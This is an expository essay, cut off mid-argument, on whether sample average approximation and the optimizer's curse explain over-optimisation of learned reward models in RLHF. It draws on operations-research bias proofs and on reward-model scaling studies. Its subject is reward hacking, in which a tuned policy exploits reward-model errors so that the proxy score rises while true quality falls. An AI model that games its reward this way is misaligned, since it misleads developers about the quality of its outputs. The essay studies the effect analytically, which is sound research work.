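# Does sample average approximation predict over-optimisation of learned reward models?

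## Background: sampled objectives, reward models and over-optimisation

Sample average approximation (SAA) is a standard method in operations research for making a decision whose outcome depends on chance. A planner who cannot compute the expected cost of each option draws a sample of possible outcomes, averages each option's cost over that sample, and picks the option with the lowest average. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models. Developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, use those judgements to fit a model that scores responses, and train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

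Sample average approximation and training against a learned reward model both optimise an estimate of the true objective, made from limited data. The option that scores best on a sample often does so partly by luck. A language model trained hard against a reward model can keep scoring higher while people like its responses less, which researchers call over-optimisation. The similarity suggests that over-optimisation might be the same failure in a new setting.

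### Optimising an average over a sample

Write x for the decision, w for the uncertain outcome, and G(x, w) for the cost of choosing x when w happens. The planner wants to minimise the expected cost

g(x) = E[G(x, w)].

Often nobody can compute this expectation, either because the distribution of w is unknown or because w has too many possible values. Shapiro (2001), in *Monte Carlo Simulation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, gives the example of 100 independent quantities with three possible values each, which already makes 3^100 scenarios. SAA takes N draws w₁, …, w_N and minimises the sample average instead:

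ĝ_N(x) = (1/N) · [G(x, w₁) + … + G(x, w_N)].

A shopkeeper with 25 days of sales records, for instance, would choose the stock level that would have cost least on average over those days. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan (2013), in *Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization*, work through this problem with a product that costs 5, sells for 6 and can be resold for 1 if left over. A missed sale loses 1 and an unsold unit loses 4, so the best stock level is low. The SAA answer is the fifth-lowest of the 25 recorded demands, and it would change with a different 25 days of records. When they simulated demand with an average of 10 units, the true optimum was 2.23 units, while SAA gave 1.46 from 10 draws and 2.02 from 270.

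How much harm such errors do depends on the problem. For such stock decisions, Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021), in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?*, calculated the worst case over all possible demand distributions. With 20 past observations, SAA can cost 26.8% more on average than a decision made with full knowledge of the distribution, and with 100 observations 8.1% more. *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (2026) shows that SAA makes the best possible use of the data in some linear problems and is strictly worse than that in others, depending on the shape of the problem and how often extreme outcomes occur.

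Once the planner has the sample, ĝ_N is a fixed function, and the planner can run any optimisation routine on it for any number of steps. Shapiro contrasts this with methods that draw a new sample at each iteration. In stochastic approximation, the classic example, each iteration estimates the slope of g from a new draw and takes a small step downhill.

### From comparisons to a tuned policy

RLHF usually starts with a language model already trained to imitate human-written answers. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response. Such a rule is called a policy in reinforcement learning, and π₀ denotes this starting policy.

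Developers first collect comparisons by showing labellers a prompt with two or more responses and asking which they prefer. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Most of the ranked responses came from models trained only by imitation. The judgements are noisy. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons.

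Next they fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, let r(a) and r(b) be the scores of responses a and b. The probability that a labeller prefers a is then

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

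Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only differences between scores matter, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding ten to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

The fit is by maximum likelihood. Given M comparisons, in which labellers preferred aᵢ to bᵢ, developers choose the parameters of the reward model r̂ that maximise

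(1/M) · Σᵢ log σ(r̂(aᵢ) − r̂(bᵢ)).

This is an average over a finite sample, so optimising it to fit a reward model is literally SAA, with the model's parameters in place of x and a comparison in place of w. But over-optimisation appears one stage later, when developers optimise the policy against the fitted reward model. That model returns a score for any response, including responses unlike anything in the M comparisons.

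In the last step developers tune the policy π to maximise

E[r̂(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where y is a response drawn from π. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and β sets its weight. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the responses close to those on which they trained the reward model. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small, limited steps.

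The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r̂(y)/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one response scores one point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's therefore grows by a factor of exp(1/β). This factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so a smaller β means harder optimisation.

Best-of-n does not train the policy. It draws n responses from π₀, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the tuned policy's responses and fitting a new reward model. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop, though only some of their comparisons came from tuned policies.

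### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence in the penalty is also the usual yardstick for the amount of optimisation. Its definition is

KL(π‖π₀) = E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))], with y drawn from the tuned policy π.

To calculate the divergence, we divide each response's probability under the tuned policy by its probability under the starting policy, take the logarithm, and average over the responses the tuned policy produces. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

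For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

It follows from an argument about ranks. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log ratio in the definition equals log n + (n−1)·log u. The average of log u for the selected response is −1/n, so the log ratio averages log n − (n−1)/n. With n = 1,000 this is 6.908 − 0.999, or 5.9 nats, so a typical selected response is about 370 times as likely as it was under the starting policy. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples adds only about four more nats.

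The rank argument assumes that no response turns up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is an upper bound. In their counterexample, the model has two equally likely responses, so the policy can move by at most log 2 (0.69 nats) however large n is, whereas the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every response has a probability far below 1/n². For n = 1,000 that means far below one in a million, which is normally true of long texts but not of one-word answers.

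KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing how far different methods have optimised. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both when it improves the responses and when over-optimisation makes them worse.

### Shortfall and over-optimisation

The proxy reward is the score from the reward model being optimised, and the true reward is the quality that this score is meant to measure. Researchers can estimate the true reward by asking people to judge the tuned policy's responses, but doing so at every stage of training is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons that it labelled, and treated its scores as the true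 reward.

The comparison with SAA depends on distinguishing two problems that can arise as optimisation proceeds. The first is a shortfall, where the proxy reward has gained more than the true reward. The second is over-optimisation, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define as a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

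Suppose the proxy reward and the true reward both start at zero, and after some training the proxy reward is 2 and the true reward is 1.2, a shortfall of 0.8. Training then continues until the proxy reward reaches 3. If the true reward is now 1.5, the shortfall has almost doubled, but the responses have improved and stopping earlier would have been a mistake. If the true reward has instead fallen to 0.9, the extra training made the responses worse. Only this second case is over-optimisation.

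The shortfall grows whenever the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward. Over-optimisation requires the true reward to fall while the proxy rises. Over-optimisation therefore always widens the shortfall, but the shortfall can also widen indefinitely while the true reward rises or levels off. Stiennon and colleagues observed a fall with human judges, whose preference for the tuned summaries first rose and then dropped as optimisation continued.

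A fall in true reward is also easier to measure than a shortfall, because it compares the true reward with its own earlier value and needs no adjustment. A shortfall is a difference between two scores, so it is meaningful only when both are on a common scale. Gao and colleagues had to shift every reward model so that the starting policy averaged zero, and then rescale the scores.

### The question and three candidate answers

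Work on SAA usually minimises a cost and work on RLHF maximises a reward, so the signs need care. Reading cost as minus reward lines the two up:

| | SAA | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Choice to make | decision x | policy π, or one of n responses |
| Real aim | low expected cost g(x) | high true reward |
| Function optimised | sample average ĝ_N(x) | proxy reward |
| Data behind it | N draws of w | M comparisons |
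| Flattering error | sampled cost too low | proxy reward too high |

*Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality to show that SAA is optimistically biased, meaning that the sampled minimum is on average at or below the true minimum. In RLHF, where reward is maximised, the equivalent would be a highest proxy reward above the highest achievable true reward. A false optimum, a point that is optimal for the sampled objective but not for the true one, is therefore a valley in SAA and a peak in RLHF.

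Specialists differ on how overfitting to a finite sample relates to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and over-optimisation as an effect of the same law. Lambert separates the two in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. In overfitting, the training and held-out scores measure the same task on different data, whereas in over-optimisation "the metric itself was never quite right". He lists several possible causes of over-optimisation, including a reward model that cannot represent the preferences, overfitting during reward model training, and faults in the policy's optimisation, and he says it is an open question which of them is responsible.

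There are three accounts of why over-optimisation happens. The first is selected sampling error. A reward model fitted to finite and noisy comparisons scores some responses too high by chance, and optimisation favours those responses. The second is thin coverage. Liu and colleagues describe how tuning shifts the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, where a good fit to that data does not guarantee accurate scores. The third is that the reward model contains errors that more data of the same kind would not remove. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models one such error, in which labellers' choices reward a spurious feature with no intrinsic connection to whether a response is acceptable.

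Any of the three can produce a shortfall. They differ in whether the true reward must also fall, and in what happens when developers collect more comparisons or refit the reward model.

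## How the minimiser of a sampled average exploits sampling error

Selected sampling error is easiest to study in sample average approximation (SAA), where researchers can write down both the sampled objective and the true one. They can prove which way the error biases the result and calculate how much data is enough to make the error small.

### Why the sampled minimum is too low

Let v* be the lowest true expected cost of any option, and let v̂_N be the lowest sampled cost, the minimum of ĝ_N(x) over all x. If the planner fixes an option x before drawing the sample, the expected value of ĝ_N(x) is g(x), so the estimate is unbiased. The bias in v̂_N comes from taking the minimum after drawing the sample.

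To see this, pick any option x. Whatever the draws turn out to be, the lowest sampled cost cannot be higher than the sampled cost of x:

v̂_N ≤ ĝ_N(x).

Averaging both sides over all possible samples gives E[v̂_N] ≤ g(x). This holds for every option, including the one that is truly best, so

E[v̂_N] ≤ v*.

Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) proved this with almost no assumptions in *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs*. The costs need not be smooth or convex, and the options can be whole numbers. They explain that a decision in the true problem must hedge against every possible outcome, while a decision in the sampled problem need only do well on the N outcomes in the sample. They write that "we over-optimize" because of this "inside information".

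They also proved that the expected bias never grows as the sample gets larger. Suppose the planner has N + 1 draws and leaves out one at a time. This gives N + 1 different averages, each over N draws. Every draw appears in exactly N of them, so the mean of these leave-one-out averages is the full average:

ĝ_{N+1}(x) = (1/(N+1)) · [ĝ^(−1)(x) + … + ĝ^(−(N+1))(x)],

where ĝ^(−i) omits draw i. Minimising the left side means finding one x that suits all the terms together. Minimising each term separately allows a different x for each, so the result can only be lower or the same. Each separate minimum comes from N independent draws and has expected value E[v̂_N]. Therefore

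E[v̂_N] ≤ E[v̂_{N+1}] ≤ v*.

Mak and colleagues credit Norkin, Pflug and Ruszczynski (1996) with independently establishing the same result in *A Branch and Bound Method for Stochastic Global Optimization*.

A coin toss illustrates both facts. Let W be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let option A cost W and option B cost −W. Both have a true cost of zero, but after one toss, one of them always appears to cost −1. The expected sampled minimum is −1 with one toss, −0.5 with two, −0.5 with three and −0.375 with four. Adding tosses never increases the bias, though it can leave it unchanged, as it does from two tosses to three.

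The theorem is about the average over many samples, and a single sample can err in the other direction. In the stock problem that Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan simulated, the true minimum cost was −1.07, meaning an expected profit of 1.07. The sampled minimum was −1.11 with 10 draws, but −0.84 with 30 and −0.98 with 90. The estimated value can also be badly wrong when the decision is right. In their version with a limited set of equally likely demand values, 30 draws gave a sampled minimum of −2.50 against a true minimum of −1.50, yet the stock level that SAA recommended, 3 units, was one of the best possible.

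### How large the bias is

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 options that all have a true cost of 0. The planner averages 25 independent observations of each option's cost, each with normal noise of standard deviation 1, so each average has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. The lowest of 1,000 independent normal errors lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations below zero, so the apparent best option scores about −0.65 even though its true cost is 0. With a hundred times as many observations of each option, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the apparent best option scores about −0.065, which is a tenth of the earlier bias.

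In this example each option has its own observations, but SAA scores all the options on the same draws, which usually makes the bias smaller. If a shopkeeper's 25 recorded days were unusually busy, stock levels of 9 and 10 both look better than they are by almost the same amount, so the comparison between them barely changes. If the errors of the 1,000 options had a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the bias with 25 draws would be about 0.2 instead of 0.65. The error that all the options share moves every score together and averages out to zero over repeated samples. Only the remaining error affects which option wins, and its standard deviation is √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.32, times that of the full error.

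Sharing draws does not always help. In the coin example the two options' errors are exact opposites, so whenever one looks worse than it is, the other looks better. If each option had its own coin, the expected minimum after one toss of each would be −0.5 instead of −1.

The bias also tends to be larger when many options are optimal or nearly so, as Kleywegt and Shapiro found in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*. The case of 1,000 equal options is an extreme example. According to Kim, Pasupathy and Henderson (2015) in *A Guide to Sample Average Approximation*, the bias generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. It shrinks faster if there is a single best option, and in proportion to 1/N if the shape of the true cost also meets some further conditions.

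The faster rate applies to estimating an average. Let W have variance 1, and let the loss from guessing x be (x − W)². The best guess is the true mean of W, which has an expected loss of 1. SAA picks the mean of the N draws. Its sampled loss averages 1 − 1/N, and its true expected loss averages 1 + 1/N. With 25 draws, the sampled loss averages 0.96, which is below the lowest possible expected loss, while the true expected loss averages 1.04.

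In numerical experiments, Dentcheva and Lin (2021), in *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization*, found that the bias could remain significant at large sample sizes. They propose replacing each data point with a distribution of nearby values before optimising, so that the solution cannot depend too closely on the exact points in the sample. For least-squares regression, if these values are normally distributed around each data point, the method is equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients.

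### False local optima

So far the planner has found the lowest point of the sampled function. Many optimisation routines find only a local minimum, a point lower than the points around it, and sampling can create local minima where the true function has none.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a bus timetable. Passengers arrive at random times between 0 and 1, and a last bus comes at time 1. In the simplest version, the planner chooses the time x of one earlier bus to minimise total waiting time. Suppose the sample is a single day on which passengers arrived at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

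A bus before 0.2 collects nobody, and the three passengers wait 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.4 in total. A bus at exactly 0.2 collects the first passenger, and the total drops to 0.6. Moving the bus later makes that passenger wait without helping anyone else, so the total climbs towards 0.9 as the bus time approaches 0.5. At 0.5 the bus also collects the second passenger, and the total drops to 0.4. The total then climbs towards 1.2, drops to 1.1 when the bus comes at 0.9, and climbs back to 1.4. The sampled function therefore has local minima at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with values of 0.6, 0.4 and 1.1.

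The expected waiting time has none of these drops. If λ is the average number of passengers, it equals

(λ/2) · [x² + (1 − x)²],

a smooth curve with one minimum, at x = 0.5. With λ = 3 its value there is 0.75, compared with 1.02 at x = 0.2 and 1.23 at x = 0.9. A search that starts at 0.3 and only moves downhill on the sampled function will go to 0.2 and stop, although on the true curve it should have gone the other way.

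More data does not remove these false optima. When the planner averages over N days, a passenger who arrived at time T still causes a drop of (1 − T)/N at x = T. A record of 100 days would have around 300 drops, none larger than 0.01. After the earliest passenger's arrival, the sampled curve always rises between drops, even to the left of 0.5, where the true curve falls. Kim and colleagues conclude that the slope of the sampled function provides no useful information about the true one. A method that follows the slope can fail at any sample size, but one that compares values across the whole range gets closer to 0.5 as N grows.

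Smoothness helps, but only partly. Suppose a planner solves sampled problems with more and more samples, and the solutions converge to a point. *Convergence theory for nonconvex stochastic programming with an application to mixed logit* (Bastin, Cirillo and Toint, 2006) reviews conditions under which that point must be a critical point of the true function, which away from the boundary means a point where the slope is zero. It need not be a minimum, even if every solution was a local minimum of its sampled problem.

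Their counterexample again uses a fair coin, W = ±1. The decision z lies between −1 and 1, and its cost is z³ − zW/2. Since W averages zero, the true expected cost is z³, and its only minimum is at z = −1. In a sample, the average m of W is positive about half the time. The sampled cost z³ − mz/2 then has a second local minimum at z = √(m/6). With 58 heads in 100 tosses, m is 0.16 and this false optimum is at z = 0.16, where the true cost is about 0.004, compared with −1 at the true minimum. As the sample grows, m tends to zero and the false optimum moves towards z = 0, where z³ is flat but has no minimum.

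Bastin and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if there is a fixed distance, the same for every sample size, within which each sampled solution is the best point. In the counterexample that distance shrinks to zero with m, because the false optimum beats only those points on its left that are within 3√(m/6) of it. They also give a version of the result that puts a lower limit on the curvature at the sampled solutions.

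### How much data makes the error small

By the ordinary law of large numbers, the sampled cost of any one option approaches its true cost as N grows. That isn't enough to protect a planner who picks the lowest score, because at each N a different option might have a large error. What the planner needs is the uniform law of large numbers, under which the largest error over all options tends to zero:

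max over x of |ĝ_N(x) − g(x)| → 0.

Suppose no option's error exceeds some amount d. Let x̂ be the option with the lowest sampled cost and x* the one with the lowest true cost. Then

g(x̂) ≤ ĝ_N(x̂) + d ≤ ĝ_N(x*) + d ≤ g(x*) + 2d.

The middle step holds because x̂ has the lowest sampled cost. So x̂ is at most 2d worse than the best option, and the true cost of SAA's solution approaches the optimum as d goes to zero.

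The uniform law always holds when the number of options is finite. According to Kim and colleagues, it also holds for a continuous range of options if the range is closed and bounded, extreme costs are not too frequent, and the cost is continuous at any given x with probability one. The bus problem meets these conditions despite the jumps in its cost, since the chance that a passenger arrives at exactly time x is zero.

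Uniform convergence fails when the options are flexible enough to fit any sample. Let W be a random number between 0 and 1, and let the planner name any finite list of numbers, with a cost of −1 if W is on the list and 0 otherwise. Every finite list has a true expected cost of 0, but a planner who lists the N sampled numbers gets a sampled cost of −1, however large N is. The largest error over all lists therefore stays at 1, even though the sampled cost of each fixed list converges to its true expected cost as N grows.

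For a finite number of options K there is an explicit bound, which Shapiro attributes to his work with Kleywegt and Homem-de-Mello. The planner wants an option whose true cost is within ε of the best, and accepts a probability α of failing to get one. If the planner solves the sampled problem exactly and ε is small, it is enough to have

N ≥ (3σ²/ε²) · log(K/α).

Here σ² is the largest variance of the difference in cost between a best option and one that is more than ε worse. Both options are scored on the same draws, and the bound accounts for this by using the variance of the difference, in which their shared errors cancel out.

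The logarithm comes from adding up probabilities. The chance that a particular bad option looks good enough to be chosen is at most exp(−Nε²/(3σ²)). With at most K bad options, the chance that any of them does is at most K times that. Setting this equal to α and solving for N gives the bound. For a variance of 1 it requires the following numbers of draws:

| Options | Tolerance ε | Chance of failure | Draws needed |
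|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1% | about 3,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1% | about 5,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% | about 6,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 1% | about 22,100 |

Multiplying the number of options by a thousand adds only about 2,000 draws, but halving the tolerance quadruples the number of draws required. For a decision with several continuous variables, Shapiro lays a grid over the possible values. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. The required sample depends on the logarithm of the number of grid points, so it grows only linearly with the number of variables.

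Kim and colleagues give a version of the bound with a constant of 2 instead of 3, for costs whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. This would lower the required sample size for a million options to about 3,700. They and Shapiro both consider such bounds too conservative for choosing a sample size in practice.

The variance can matter far more than the number of options. Kleywegt and Shapiro constructed a problem with only three options. With the free parameter in their example set to 1,000, the safe option always costs 0. The second usually costs −1, but costs 2,000 in a rare event with probability 1 in 1,001. The third usually costs 2, but costs −1,000 in the same event. Both risky options have a true expected cost of about 1, so the safe one is best. If the rare event is missing from the sample, the second option looks best. If the event is present and the sample has 500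 draws or fewer, the third option looks better than the safe one. SAA therefore chooses wrongly for every sample of up to 500 draws. The variance in the formula is about 4,000 for this problem.

In problems at the other extreme, the true cost rises steeply on all sides of the best decision, as it often does when costs are made up of straight-line segments. Shapiro reports that the probability of finding exactly the best decision then approaches one exponentially fast as the number of draws grows. The estimated cost still converges slowly, because each extra digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many draws.

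### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (*The optimizer's curse*, 2006) studied the same selection effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the recommended alternative is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The SAA theorem compares the lowest sampled cost with the lowest true cost, whereas Smith and Winkler compare the chosen option's estimate with its own true value and call the difference disappointment. Since the chosen option's true cost can't be below the true minimum, the expected disappointment is at least as large as the SAA bias. In the example of guessing an average from 25 draws, the bias is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, while the expected disappointment is 1.04 − 0.96 = 0.08.

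With three alternatives of equal true value and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It falls as the true values move apart, because the best alternative then has the highest estimate more often. The original paper overstated how quickly it falls because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. When each true value is one unit above the next, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first published, even though the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time. With a separation of three units, it falls to 0.07. The disappointment grows with the number of alternatives, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 equal alternatives.

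Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst combines the estimates with a prior distribution, which describes how the true values are likely to be spread, and ranks the alternatives by their posterior means, the expected true values given all the data. This removes the expected disappointment because the choice depends only on data that the posterior means already take into account.

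Suppose again that there are 1,000 options with 25 observations each, but that their true costs are now normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sampling error also has a standard deviation of 0.2, so half the variance in the scores is noise, and each option's posterior mean is half its score. The lowest score will be about −0.92. That option's posterior mean is −0.46, which is also its true cost on average.

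When the options' scores are equally precise, this correction changes the estimates but not their ranking. When precision differs, it can change which option is chosen. In the same setting, a score of −0.50 from 25 observations shrinks by half, to −0.25, while a score of −0.40 from 100 observations shrinks by a fifth, to −0.32, which makes the second option the better choice.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the correction is only as good as the prior. If the analyst had assumed that true costs vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, twice the real figure, the lowest score of −0.92 would have shrunk only to −0.73, and the option would still have cost 0.27 more than expected. One solution is to use a hierarchical prior, with the spread of the true costs estimated from the scores. The 1,000 scores here would have a variance of about 0.08. Subtracting the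 known noise variance of 0.04 leaves about 0.04, the correct variance for the true costs.

### Re-scoring on a fresh sample

The standard check, which needs no prior, is to score the chosen solution again on new draws. Because the planner chose the solution before seeing these draws, its average cost over them is an unbiased estimate of its true cost. In the example with 1,000 equal options, the winner scored −0.65, but its score on another 25 observations would be around 0, give or take 0.2.

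Norkin and colleagues built such a check into their search method, which divides the options into regions and discards those that look unpromising. Before discarding any, the method takes new independent observations at the best solution found so far and compares the other regions with the result.

Scoring a solution usually takes much less computation than finding it, so Kleywegt and Shapiro recommend using a larger sample for scoring. Mak and colleagues did this on four planning problems, including one about adding capacity to a communications network with 86 random quantities. For that problem, they solved 30 sampled versions with 1,000 draws each, and the sampled minima averaged 9.22. They then averaged the 30 solutions and scored the result on 100,000 fresh draws, which gave 9.98. The average of the sampled minima tends to be below the true minimum and the score on fresh draws tends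 to be above it, so apart from sampling error their solution was at most 0.76, or about 8%, worse than the best possible. The corresponding gap for a problem about positioning a fleet of trucks was 0.4%, with only 25 draws per sampled problem.

They also measured the gap more precisely by scoring an earlier solution and each new sampled optimum on the same draws, then subtracting, instead of estimating the two figures from separate draws. Most of the noise cancels, for the same reason that shared draws reduce the bias. For the truck problem, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the gap fell from 2,616 to 187, on a total cost of about 254,000.

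A fresh score is unbiased only if the planner doesn't use it to choose a solution. Kleywegt and Shapiro suggest solving several sampled problems, re-scoring all the solutions on a large sample and keeping the best. The winner's score is still biased downward because it is the lowest of several noisy scores, but the bias is much smaller. With 20 equally good candidates, unit noise and 10,000 independent fresh draws for each, the bias would be about 0.02. A planner who wants an unbiased score for the final choice needs another sample.

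New draws are easy to get from a simulator. A shopkeeper with 25 days of records has to hold some of them back, and so makes the decision with less data. The new draws must also come from the distribution that will apply when the decision is used. If the simulator is wrong, the original and fresh scores will contain the same error.

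## The case that over-optimisation is selected sampling error

Suppose a language model can give 1,000 different answers to a prompt, all equally good. Labellers compare each answer 100 times with a reference answer of the same quality. Some answers win more than half the time by luck, and the luckiest wins about 66 comparisons. With the reference answer's score fixed at zero, maximum likelihood gives this lucky answer a score of log(66/34), or 0.66. A policy tuned hard enough against these scores will give this answer almost every time, which raises the proxy reward by about 0.66 without changing the true reward.

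On the sampling-error account, the same thing happens in RLHF on a much larger scale. The preference data are the sample, the reward model is the estimated objective, and the tuned policy is the optimiser's choice. Gao and colleagues class overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is a score on a finite set of samples. Over-optimisation is also a case of Goodhart's law, but that does not mean that one causes the other.

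The account does not require noisy labels. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward model always labelled the response it scored higher as the preferred one, so the labels contained no noise, and over-optimisation still appeared. Many reward functions fit a finite set of pairs about equally well, and which one training finds depends partly on which pairs were sampled.

Gao and colleagues also analyse a simple version of this mechanism, in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed, with variances v² and s², a fraction v²/(v² + s²) of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. This is the same shrinkage as in the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse. For best-of-n, they found that the true reward follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and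 β are fitted constants. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the difference between its slope and α as the amount of selected noise. They attribute most of the βd term instead to failures on responses unlike the training data.

### Two optimisations instead of one

RLHF involves two optimisations, and only the first, fitting the reward model, is SAA. Its cost function is the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. The second optimisation, tuning the policy, takes the fitted model r̂ as given, so Liu and colleagues call the fitted reward a "surrogate objective".

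The proof that SAA is optimistically biased therefore applies to the log-loss. On average, the lowest log-loss on the sampled comparisons is at or below the lowest achievable on new ones. The proof doesn't show that r̂ overrates the responses a policy ends up producing. It also assumes that the sample average for any option fixed in advance is unbiased, and maximum likelihood doesn't guarantee this for the score of a response fixed in advance.

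The link to the shortfall comes from the reward model's error. Let r* be the true reward, on the same scale as r̂, and let e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y). Subtracting the gain in true reward from the gain in proxy reward gives

shortfall = E_π[e(y)] − E_π₀[e(y)].

The shortfall is thus the rise in the average error as tuning moves probability towards responses that the model overrates.

Operations researchers call the two-step approach estimate-then-optimise. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compared it with SAA in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. In their version, the planner chooses a family of probability distributions, finds the member that best fits the data by maximum likelihood, and makes the decision that would be best if that distribution were the true one. Their integrated method instead picks the member of the family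 whose recommended decision had the lowest cost on the sample. They judge each method by its regret, the true expected cost of its decision minus the lowest possible expected cost.

The ranking depends on whether the family contains the true distribution. If it does and there is enough data, estimate-then-optimise has the lowest regret, the integrated method comes next, and SAA does worst or ties with the integrated method. This holds for the whole distribution of regret as well as its average, so estimate-then-optimise is no more likely than the others to exceed any given level of regret. If the family does not contain the true distribution, the order reverses. SAA's regret still tends to zero, but the other methods' regret can stay above zero however much data the planner collects.

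A shopkeeper who loses 1 on every unsold unit and 1 on every missed sale minimises expected loss by stocking the median demand. A shopkeeper using SAA stocks the median of the recorded demands. One who assumes normal demand stocks their mean, since a normal distribution has the same mean and median. If demand really is normal, both methods approach the best stock level as records accumulate, but the sample median varies more than the sample mean, so SAA's average regret is about 1.57 times as large as the other method's. If demand instead follows an exponential distribution, which is skewed, with a mean of 10 and a median of 6.93, SAA still approaches the median. The method that assumes normal demand approaches 10, where the expected loss is about 6% above the minimum.

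RLHF resembles estimate-then-optimise, but developers estimate the reward function itself, while the planner knows the cost function and estimates only the distribution of outcomes. Applying SAA to the choice of policy would require people to judge responses from every candidate policy, which is far too expensive. The analogy therefore supports the sampling-error account only if the reward model can represent the true reward, because its errors can then come entirely from finite data. Otherwise, some errors will remain however many comparisons developers collect.

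### The winner's curse in accurate models

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out comparisons, and high accuracy there might suggest that little error is left for a policy to exploit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines the same reassurance in management research. It studies model-based evaluation, in which researchers fit a model of outcomes, use it to choose a policy, and then estimate the policy's benefit from a model's predictions. The winner's curse is the resulting optimism in that estimate. Developers also use model-based evaluation when they cite a tuned policy's proxy reward as evidence of its quality.

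To find out how common the practice is, they searched papers from 2015 to 2024 in the journal Management Science. A keyword search returned 875 papers, and a language model narrowed these to 111. The researchers read those and kept the 55 that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 evaluated the policy with the same model that had produced it. The most common reasons papers gave for trusting the results were the model's accuracy (25 papers) and its stability when refitted to different subsets of the data (19). Only four papers trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data.

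Bastani and colleagues proved that accuracy and stability do not remove the bias, even with randomised data and sample splitting. In sample splitting, researchers fit one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it.

One proof uses a model that is slightly wrong. Suppose experimenters assign doses at random between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the dose increases to 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.003, and predicts an outcome of 0.995 at the highest dose. The analyst recommends that dose, but the actual outcome is 0. The proof assumes unlimited data, so fitting a second model to a separate half of the data gives the same line and the same false prediction.

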